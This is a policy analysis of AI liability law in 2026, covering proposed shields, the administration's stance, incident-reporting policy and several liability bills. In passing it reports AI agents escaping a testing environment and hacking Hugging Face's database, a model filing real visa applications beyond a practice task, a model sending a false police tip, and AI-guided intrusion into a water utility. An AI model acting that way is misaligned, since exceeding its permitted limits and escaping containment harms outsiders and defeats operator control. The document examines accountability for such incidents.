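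Conditions can also favor companies that find them easy to meet. When OpenAI publicly backed California's frontier safety law in August 2026, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the law might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. Immunity for those who comply would add to that advantage. Trading immunity for compliance might still be worthwhile if the government got something it could not otherwise require, but neither OpenAI's proposal nor SB 3444 identified anything of that kind.

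### Competition with China

Lehane told the White House that China's Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing. State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so in Lehane's view they could burden only American companies. Ted Cruz made a similar point when he blocked Hawley's bill to exclude AI from Section 230. Protection can also be defended on safety grounds, because if lawsuits make American models more expensive or more restricted, some users will switch to a free Chinese model whose developer American courts can't practically reach.

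But most American businesses that use a Chinese model can be sued in American courts. If the card printer's losses had come from an agent that the bank built on DeepSeek, the printer could still sue the bank, and the bank would have little hope of making DeepSeek pay its share. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer an American developer, which can share the cost when its model fails. A shield would take this advantage away from American developers.

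Lehane's submission also does not estimate what liability costs American developers. Its list of China's advantages includes the state's ability to mobilize energy, data and talent quickly, and its influence over countries that need technology and infrastructure money. Protection from lawsuits would change none of these. It would also leave other American companies to absorb the cost of accidents, such as the card printer's $50 million loss. The China argument could justify some limit on liability if there were evidence that lawsuits were slowing American developers substantially, but Lehane and Cruz offered none, so for now it does not succeed.

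## The Trump administration's case for existing law and no shield

Like the industry, the Trump administration worries about China, dislikes state AI laws and has resisted new federal safety rules. But in September 2026, senior officials publicly refused to protect AI companies from lawsuits. They argued that the threat of damages already gives companies a reason to be careful, which would mean Congress needs to pass neither a shield nor a safety law.

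### Bessent, Sacks and Trump

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown three days earlier.

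Bessent was blunter on CNBC on September 21. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, quotes him describing a hypothetical lab that asks the government to "take the liability off of our hands" while one of its employees warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction. Bessent said the government would refuse. He also blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked into the database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

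David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. In mid-September, Sacks promoted an interview in which another investor, Joe Lonsdale, attacked regulation and called for AI companies to be liable.

President Trump put less weight on private lawsuits. In a social media post that month, he claimed that the United States already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Eastland adds that Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand. Unlike the lawsuits Bessent relies on, which an injured company can file without anyone's permission, a prosecution happens only if officials choose to bring one.

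The administration was not united, either. When Trump set up an AI task force in early October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that it would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

### Why the threat of lawsuits might be enough

The argument rests on a calculation. Suppose the developer of the bank's AI agent estimates a 10 percent chance that the agent will break into another company's system this year and leave the developer owing $30 million, the same amount as its share of the card printer's loss. That risk costs the developer an average of $3 million a year. A $1 million testing program that cut the chance to 2 percent would lower the average cost to $600,000, saving the developer $1.4 million after the cost of testing. The developer therefore has a financial reason to run the tests even if no official designed them or knew about the danger.

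The developer also knows its own model better than an agency would. It can change its precautions within days, while a federal rule can take years to write and may describe models no longer in use. Bessent applied similar reasoning to the pace of development. A lab that thinks its next model is too dangerous can hold it back, and should bear the consequences if it releases the model anyway. If the government took over liability, the lab would keep the profits from a risky model while other people paid for the accidents.

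Sacks has also argued that the largest labs want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic on X of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders gain control of the rules or the regulators and use them to their own advantage. The cost of complying with a safety rule often depends little on a company's size. A $5 million yearly audit is a minor expense for a lab with billions in revenue, but it would take half the income of a start-up that earns $10 million. Damages in a lawsuit depend more on how much harm a company does. Senator Hawley, who favors much stricter liability than Sacks does, also distrusts regulators. At the Senate hearing in May 2023 he said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate".

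The charge is plausible, but legislators can address much of it by exempting small companies. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk, apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Lawsuits can also favor large companies, as Andreessen Horowitz argued in warning of a "liability cartel".

Taken literally, Bessent's statement also goes further than the law he was defending. It would make creators liable for whatever they build and generate, even when they had taken every reasonable precaution, whereas existing law mostly requires the victim to prove negligence. His standard is closer to the strict liability in Representative Trahan's draft bill.

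The formula is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's call, before the committee, for the development of more American open models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Strict liability would be particularly hard on the developers of such models, who cannot recall them. He probably meant only that the government should not exempt anyone from the ordinary rules.

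### Did the labs ask for a liability shield?

Bessent told CNBC that the labs had sought a liability shield from the government the previous week, and called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". The record supports only part of what he said.

Amodei had asked for the antitrust waiver for safety talks, which would not have affected claims by people injured by a model. Hawley described the request more accurately on September 17, when he complained on X that AI chief executives wanted "an antitrust exemption as a reward". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that month that governments should put guardrails around the technology, which is a request for more regulation.

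The 10 percent figure did not come from a company either. According to Pringle, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 percent and called it low. Bessent mentioned "a sitting employee" the first time he made the point, but the second time he attributed the estimate to the labs.

Bessent would have had a better case if he had looked further back. OpenAI asked the White House for "liability protections" in March 2025, and in 2026 it backed the Illinois bill with a safe harbor for catastrophic harm, then disowned the safe harbor. Anthropic opposed the same bill. Bessent was wrong about what the labs had just requested, and he grouped together companies that disagree about liability. But he reasonably suspected that some of them would accept a shield if the government offered one.

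Bessent also misjudged why Amodei wanted the waiver. Any lab can slow down on its own, as Bessent said, but it would fall behind labs that did not. If several labs agreed to slow down together, they could face an antitrust suit under existing law. Bessent may be right that the danger of a cartel outweighs the benefit of a joint slowdown, but telling each lab that it is free to stop doesn't address the problem Amodei raised.

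### The October warning

Trump's task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, began with a mandate that suited this approach. It was to prevent "overregulation" and report within 120 days, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

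Its first public test came when Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. The model had been told to fill out a practice copy of a government form, and it found the real form when the practice version failed to load. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticized the delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both cases.

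On October 9 the task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The statement did not specify the consequences.

The word "must" suggested a legal duty that mostly did not exist. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report. State reporting laws cover only some incidents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The task force had some leverage, because Ferguson's agency can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and few AI companies want a dispute with the White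 House. But a developer that did not report a minor break-in would often have violated no federal reporting rule.

The task force did not try to create a liability shield. At its first formal meeting on October 15, members discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Michael to build a system for labs to report breaches and other problems. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability."

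The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The visa applications seem to fit that definition, although nobody had hacked anything. The agencies also ask companies to share near-misses, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and find the root cause of an incident before restarting a system.

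### The November advice

By the task force's November 12 meeting, the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. The most detailed public account is Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news summary from a company that sells AI app-building tools. It says officials advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months and possibly longer, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. The officials reportedly thought older standards for regulatory action had a "chilling effect" on information sharing.

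Emergent misdates the meeting by two days, so its details should be treated with some caution, but other reports confirm its general account. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the task force as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), citing an administration statement, gives a narrower version, in which officials discussed letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". The statement mentioned AI developers separately, in connection with reporting standards.

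These accounts differ on who would benefit. Avoiding a fine after a report is valuable to a bank because banks have powerful regulators, but less valuable to an AI developer because few federal agencies could have fined the developer anyway.

A memo dated December 7 made the policy more formal. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies are to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents they aren't legally required to disclose. Agencies are also to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that companies can face for reporting. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. In this version, the 12 months are the time agencies have to do the work, and the memo does not by itself protect companies that report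 incidents now.

Emergent presents the November advice as a reversal of the October warning. The two could work together, since companies have more reason to come forward in exchange for leniency if staying silent is risky. But companies risked little by staying silent. Reuters notes that OpenAI and others had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. If the government wants candid reports, it would probably have to require them for serious incidents and offer leniency to companies that report on time.

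### What agencies cannot waive

An agency can decline to use its own powers, but it cannot waive someone else's legal claim. Neither the November advice nor the December memo would stop the card printer from suing for its $50 million or a state attorney general from enforcing state law, because a president's instructions to agencies do not bind state courts.

Even the agencies' leniency might not last. A federal agency generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so an informal promise of 12 months' restraint would leave four more years in which the agency or a new administration could decide to seek one. A company would want a signed agreement or a formal rule before relying on such a promise.

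Congress can do more, because an agency memo cannot replace the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That statute gives companies legal protection when they monitor their systems and share information about threats, and Reuters reported in November that it was due to expire in December.

The advice also leaves companies with a strong reason not to report. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Such a report helps the government prevent the next accident, but it also helps a plaintiff. If private liability is as powerful as Bessent believes, fear of lawsuits will discourage more reports than fear of regulators does, and agencies can remove only the fear of regulators. Congress could ease the fear of lawsuits by keeping incident reports out of evidence.

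### Gaps in existing law

The most immediate objection to the administration's position is that existing law may not cover what AI agents do. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. Victims can sue under the act, but since 2001 it has barred such suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. The card printer could not use it against a developer that had merely been careless, and would have to rely on state negligence law, where the developer's duty is unsettled.

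The intent requirement also limits Trump's "tremendous" criminal power. Bessent made a reasonable moral judgment when he called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management. But to win a hacking conviction, prosecutors would generally have to prove that people at the company intended the unauthorized access, and a test that got out of control suggests they did not.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, goes further in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He supports liability but thinks it is "pointless" without regulation suited to AI. That is too strong, since the card printer has a plausible claim today. He argues more convincingly that the case for liability is not a case against rules, because companies can be both liable and regulated, as airlines are. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology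 official, made the same point about cars, drugs and financial services, where companies face government standards, verification and incident reporting as well as liability.

Damages also come late, and in the extinction scenario that Bessent described on CNBC, no one would be left to sue. Marcus told Hawley at the 2023 hearing that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like someone to sue it for $100 billion. That is a good answer for harms a company can afford to pay for, but the deterrent stops growing once damages exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion sees a 1 percent chance that its model will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It has no financial reason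 to spend more than that on prevention.

The administration's actions since September suggest that it partly accepts this objection. At a White House event late that month, AI executives signed an accord that endorses independent audits, which Trump has called "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. Federal agencies also test some models before release under a voluntary program. Like regulation, these measures are meant to work before anyone is hurt, but the accord is nonbinding and a company can leave it. Their main advantage over legislation is that they can be put in place faster.

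The hardest objection for the administration to answer comes from its own policy. It relies mostly on state tort law to hold developers liable, yet in March the White House asked Congress to stop states from "penalizing" developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The two positions are compatible if "penalizing" covers only fines, or if Bessent wants developers to be liable for their own mistakes but not for their customers' crimes. But he said that creators should be liable for what they "generate" as well as what they build, and a model can generate working instructions for a criminal. If Congress adopted the White House recommendation and courts read it to include damages, that criminal's victims could lose their claim against the developer, even if the developer had carelessly skipped safeguards that would have stopped the crime.

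## The case for making AI companies easier to sue

Some members of Congress agree with Bessent that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but doubt that current law will make them do it. They want a federal statute that defines when a developer is liable and gives victims a clear right to sue. The most complete proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Newer proposals deal with AI agents that harm outsiders, as the bank's agent harmed the card printer.

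### The AI LEAD Act

The sponsors of the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) were mainly concerned with chatbots. Their one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), accuses AI companies of rushing products to market without designing them for safety, and cites the deaths of several teenagers. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product liability, objected that no court had yet found a company liable for such a death. That is a fair criticism of the bill's findings, but under the bill each family would still have to prove its own case.

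Current law is unclear on whether software is a product, but the bill would classify every "artificial intelligence system" as one. Its definition covers any software that uses algorithms or statistical models to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it might well include a spreadsheet that a bakery uses to forecast flour orders. The bill also treats a system's training data, its testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in it as part of its design. The developer of the bank's agent would therefore have trouble arguing that breaking into databases was not part of the agent's design.

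A victim could sue a developer on any of four grounds:

- **Careless design.** The card printer would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that a reasonable alternative, such as a block on using other people's passwords, would have reduced the risk. It could skip the alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define.
- **Careless warnings.** The printer would have to show that the developer knew or should have known that its model misused passwords, and did not warn the bank. Developers need not warn adults about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a child.
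- **A broken promise.** If the developer had advertised that its agents never enter a system without permission, it would be liable for harm that followed from breaking that promise, however careful it had been. The bill does not require the printer to have seen the advertisement.
- **A dangerous defect.** The developer would be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

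The strict liability ground may add less than it seems to. The bill gives no test for a dangerous defect, so judges would probably borrow one from state product liability law, whose tests often come close to negligence. The ground also depends on the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a victim of a similar break-in would have trouble suing on this ground.

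The bill's rules on proof may help plaintiffs more. Jurors could infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and had no other sole cause. This partly answers Weil's concern that AI models are too opaque for plaintiffs to explain what went wrong. The bank's decision to give its agent unrestricted access to the email archive would rule out that inference only if it was the sole cause.

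A product that violated a safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Compliance would be evidence in the developer's favor but would not rule out liability. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, a developer could pass its federal audit and still lose a jury trial.

### Who could sue, and whom

The bill defines harm to include financial injury. This would close the gap Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black hole, in which a developer may owe nothing to a stranger who has lost only money.

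But the card printer might not be able to use it. The bill lets the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. It leaves out companies, although its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another federal statute meant only a human being. A judge would probably dismiss the suit if the card printer were a corporation, but let it proceed if one person owned the shop in their own name. The sponsors could fix this by changing "individual" to "person", which the bill already defines to include corporations.

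The bank would usually escape the federal suit. The bill treats a deployer as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and the bank used the model as the developer intended. The court would have to dismiss the bank if the developer was in the case and able to pay. The printer could still sue the bank for negligence under state law. But the bill does not specify whether jurors in the federal case should reduce the damages the developer owes to account for the bank's carelessness. With the bank 40 percent at fault, that reduction would be $20 million.

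If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. Suppose a dental clinic buys scheduling software from a start-up that later goes bankrupt, and a patient then sues over a defect in it. The clinic could be strictly liable for a design it could not have checked. The rule protects victims and gives businesses a reason to avoid developers that cannot pay, including foreign ones. (The bill also requires foreign developers to appoint a U.S. agent to receive lawsuits.) But the rule puts a heavy burden on small customers, which Congress could reduce by requiring developers to carry insurance.

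A developer could not use a contract or terms of service to make people waive their rights under the bill, rule out "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit its liability. The language about forums seems aimed at clauses that send disputes to private arbitration or forbid class actions. It would matter most to a chatbot's users, who, unlike the card printer, have to accept the company's terms.

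The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary, describes the bill as a safety net of minimal protection and counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. The sponsors promise "more predictable legal outcomes", but developers would have to follow the federal rules plus any stricter rules each state added. The bill would therefore do nothing about the patchwork of state laws that the industry complains about, though it would give federal appeals courts one text to interpret.

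The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, warns that this raises due process and fairness problems. Courts usually let Congress impose civil liability for past conduct if it does so clearly, so the provision might survive. But companies cannot go back and take precautions, so the only good reason for the provision is to compensate people already harmed.

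### Trahan's draft on AI agents

Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. According to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the draft aims to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. As Wu reported, it would help third parties, meaning people like the card printer who neither bought the agent nor agreed to anyone's terms. It also complements Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which does not expressly let victims sue.

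The two liability bills differ most on fault. Under the AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff has to show that the developer broke a promise or was careless, or that the product was defective. Trahan's draft, as Stanciuc reported, would hold even careful developers liable. A trial would then focus on whether the agent caused the loss and how large it was. The agent's logs would be the most important evidence, and the developer or the bank usually has them. Requiring companies to keep logs would therefore help plaintiffs almost as much as the change in the fault standard.

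They also differ on who can be sued. The AI LEAD Act reaches some deployers, while Trahan's draft concentrates on developers. Concentrating on developers makes it easier for the victim to know whom to sue, and it puts the cost on the company that can change the model. But it does little to make the bank more careful about which files and passwords its agent can reach. A developer could charge careless customers more or refuse to sell to them, though it may know little about how they set up their agents.

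A strict rule about agents also has to address crimes that people use agents to commit. If a bank employee told the agent to break into the printer's database, the case for making a careful developer pay would be much weaker, because the agent would have done what a person wanted. But if any human instruction let developers avoid liability, they would search their logs for an ambiguous instruction. Exempting only harm that a person intended would be a reasonable compromise.

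### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

The Senate's push came from a homeland security subcommittee that Hawley chairs. On September 30, 2026, partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, it held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan effort to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models.

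Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product. If a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that most Republicans on the panel did not join him. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and AI fraud. The senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, argued that the country could not depend on voluntary commitments. Richard Blumenthal promoted a separate bill with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI.

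Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, addressed liability more directly than the other witnesses. Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases, because the common law is flexible enough for new situations. But Ohm said the intent requirement in hacking laws was written with human perpetrators in mind. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports two of Ohm's proposals. One would let consumers sue developers and deployers under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, when an agent commits a cyberattack. The other would impose strict liability for AI-related cyber incidents that kill or seriously injure people. The card printer could sue under the first proposal only if Congress extended it to businesses, and could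 not sue under the second because nobody was hurt.

The other witnesses concentrated on oversight. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Chris Painter, president of the model-testing organization METR, asked for more public disclosure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent researchers to have the same access to AI companies as employees, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted developers to share their incident logs. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI model that had guided attackers into a water utility's control network, where they tried stolen or guessed credentials more than 2,800 times. A human chose that target, so the attackers could face ordinary hacking charges. Hawley and the White House framework seem furthest apart on whether the developer should also pay.

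Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced their own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, the next day. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account of its terms. The bill would amend the hacking law to impose civil and criminal liability on operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has raised the possibility of jail for executives.

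According to Roll Call, however, Hawley proposed liability for *reckless* design and deployment, which would not cover a developer that merely overlooked a risk. The phrase "should have known" points to negligence. Since most advanced models can now hack to some degree, almost every large developer should know that its agents could, and nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Negligence is a workable standard for damages but a harsh one for prison. Congress has occasionally made carelessness a crime, as it did for water pollution, but it would be wiser to reserve prison for executives who knew about the danger.

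The drafters also have to address the hacking law's existing bar on suits over negligently designed software. If that bar stays, a developer could cite it to seek dismissal of the claims the bill is supposed to create. Ohm's proposal would have the same problem.

| | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act draft | Hawley-Murphy bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Carelessness, or none if the product was defective or broke a promise | None | Carelessness or recklessness for developers, depending on the account; knowledge for operators |
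| Main thing to prove | A defect or lapse, which jurors may infer from a malfunction | That the agent caused the harm | A hack and missing safeguards |
| Defendants | Developers, and some deployers | Developers | Developers and operators |
| Who could bring a case | Individuals and attorneys general | Third parties harmed by an agent | Attorneys general, and probably victims |
| Stage | Introduced in September 2025 | Discussion draft | Announced on October 1, 2026 |

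### What Democrats plan for January

Democrats can choose which of these bills get hearings and votes once they take over both chambers in January. Reuters reported in November that they were preparing legislation to require independent testing of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protections and clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Its sources were lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) notes that the report did not identify a specific bill.

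Trahan's draft and the AI LEAD Act are the obvious starting points, although the AI LEAD Act would need a new lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring from the Senate. There are also testing bills. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed mandatory testing before release as part of a package he promoted after the Hugging Face break-in.

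Passing any of them will be difficult. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would have to win over several Republicans besides Hawley, and President Trump could veto the result. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A liability bill might still attract more Republicans than a licensing or testing regime would, because Democrats could quote Bessent, who has already told Congress that AI's creators should be liable for what they build.

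### Paying the people who are hurt

The simplest argument for these bills is that people who did nothing wrong should not have to pay for harm caused by someone else's product. Even Hyperdimensional, which is wary of expanding liability, grants that advocates of expansion have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses should bear the risks of AI systems they lack the expertise to evaluate. Judges could eventually solve the problem without Congress, but LawAI told senators that courts may respond slowly because they can rule only on the facts in front of them. If judges take ten years to decide whether developers owe a duty to strangers who lose money, a small supplier that an AI agent defrauds this year may be out of business before they decide.

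Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to compensate people. A victim's lawyer often takes about a third of the award, the defense costs money too, and a case that goes to trial can take years. The no-fault fund Haykel describes could pay sooner and to more people. Such a fund works best when injuries are common and easy to recognize, as with workplace accidents. AI harms are too varied for that at present, since it would be hard to write one payment schedule for a corrupted database, a missed tumor and a false accusation of fraud. Lawsuits are therefore the better choice for now, and the AI LEAD Act would improve them by letting plaintiffs recover attorneys' fees, which would make smaller claims worth bringing.

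### Liability for words

Chatbots harm people mostly through the words they produce, so a broad liability rule may restrict speech. The AI LEAD Act's findings describe a framework that does not implicate "expressive speech", but its definition of harm includes injury to reputation, emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior" in ways that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

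Suppose a chatbot accurately tells a user that health inspectors closed a local restaurant twice last year, and the owner loses customers. Libel law would protect that answer because it is true, but the bill does not require the statement to be false. The owner's claim would probably still fail, because the owner would have to prove a defective design and a judge would apply the First Amendment whatever the bill's wording. But the developer might still make its chatbot refuse questions about local businesses, and users would lose accurate information without any court having ruled on it.

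Supporters can answer that many of the worst cases concern design choices, such as keeping a suicidal teenager in conversation for hours or not connecting the user to a person who could help, rather than opinions or facts. That distinction is sound but doesn't cover every case, since a chatbot's design affects people mainly through its words. Congress could help by limiting the reputation claim to false statements. The dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of insurance fraud would still have a good case, but the restaurant owner would have none.

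### Incentives before the regulators arrive

The administration's argument about incentives also supports these bills, since liability can take effect before Congress creates an agency or an agency writes a rule. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the same case. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin said the AI LEAD Act would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The child-safety group Fairplay pointed to social media, where families sued only after the harm had spread.

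Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too early for AI liability. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argues that the norms of AI development are still forming, so judges have no settled practice to compare a developer with, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers most. Frazier therefore favored the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Weil answers that a moratorium would remove the accountability that is emerging without replacing it.

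The complaint about vagueness is fair for some drafts. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the duty in Senator Blackburn's draft as one to prevent foreseeable harm. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, nearly every kind of harm is foreseeable, and no developer can prevent all of it. A duty to take reasonable care is much clearer, because jurors can ask what testing and safeguards would have cost and what other developers were doing. The young car industry faced negligence suits under that standard half a century before the federal government set safety standards for cars. The immaturity of AI is a reason to draft the duty carefully, but if Congress waited for norms to settle, the companies would set them alone.

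### Internal documents and industry capture

A lawsuit can bring out information that regulators and journalists do not get. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence, a plaintiff can demand test results and emails and question engineers under oath. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. A plaintiff with a related claim could compel the company to produce those warnings, which a newspaper cannot do.

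The public may still learn little from lawsuits, because most settle and defendants often insist on secrecy as a condition. Judges also routinely let companies keep documents confidential during a case. The AI LEAD Act has no rule about either practice. Congress could forbid settlements that hide a danger to the public, as Florida does. It could also easily add to either liability bill the narrow protection for incident reports that Andreessen Horowitz favors, which would ease developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves.

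Hawley also prefers lawsuits because he does not trust the companies to help write rules. At the September hearing he complained that AI executives would "love to have regulation" as long as they could write it themselves. A regulatory agency deals with the same few companies for years. It may hire from them, and its staff may hope to work for them. Jurors serve once, and the law forbids companies to lobby them.

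A company can still lobby the legislators who decide what jurors may hear. OpenAI's request for liability protections and its early support for the Illinois safe harbor were attempts to change the rules before a case began. Plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, and they profit from broad liability whether or not it makes anyone safer. Lawsuits are therefore only somewhat harder for the industry to capture than an agency, mainly because anyone with a claim can start one. That advantage depends on Congress leaving private suits in place when it passes a safety law.

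### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil has argued since early 2024 that negligence law is too weak for advanced AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies the need to prove negligence as one of current law's two main failings. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) applies the criticism to the conduct of agents.

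The argument for strict liability concerns the risk that remains after a developer has been careful. In the earlier example, a testing program cut the chance of a costly break-in from 10 percent to 2 percent a year, which left an average loss of $600,000 a year. If the agent broke in anyway, a developer that had run the tests would probably owe nothing under negligence law, so strangers would bear that average loss. Under strict liability the developer would bear it, which would give it a reason to look for precautions that no jury would have thought to demand, such as a new training method or a slower release. The developer would also have to consider whether the product was worth selling at all, a question that rarely comes up in a negligence trial.

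Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the core problem is that developers and their customers enjoy most of the benefits of advanced AI while outsiders bear much of the risk. Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, similarly argues in *'Strict liability'* that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies "seeking fortunes".

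Critics reply that strict liability could drive useful products off the market. Suppose a free AI model that helps small clinics is worth $100 million a year to the public but earns its developer $5 million. If strict liability would cost the developer an average of $8 million a year, it will withdraw the model, even though the public gains far more than the accidents cost. A developer that sells its model can often raise its price instead, because customers who benefit will pay a little more. The objection is therefore weak for a company that sells agents to banks, but much stronger for developers of free and open models, who cannot charge for the benefit.

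Small developers have a related complaint about the AI LEAD Act. It has no exemption for them, and because it covers "distribution" as well as sale, a student who posts a free tool online could be strictly liable for a defect in it. Congress could limit strict liability to very large companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its toughest duties, and leave everyone else under negligence law. People injured by a small developer's model would then have to prove carelessness, as they do today.

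Weil's most ambitious idea is to use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers in advance for the risk of disasters so large that nobody could collect damages for them. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, he gives the examples of human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and an accident that kills a million people, which would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

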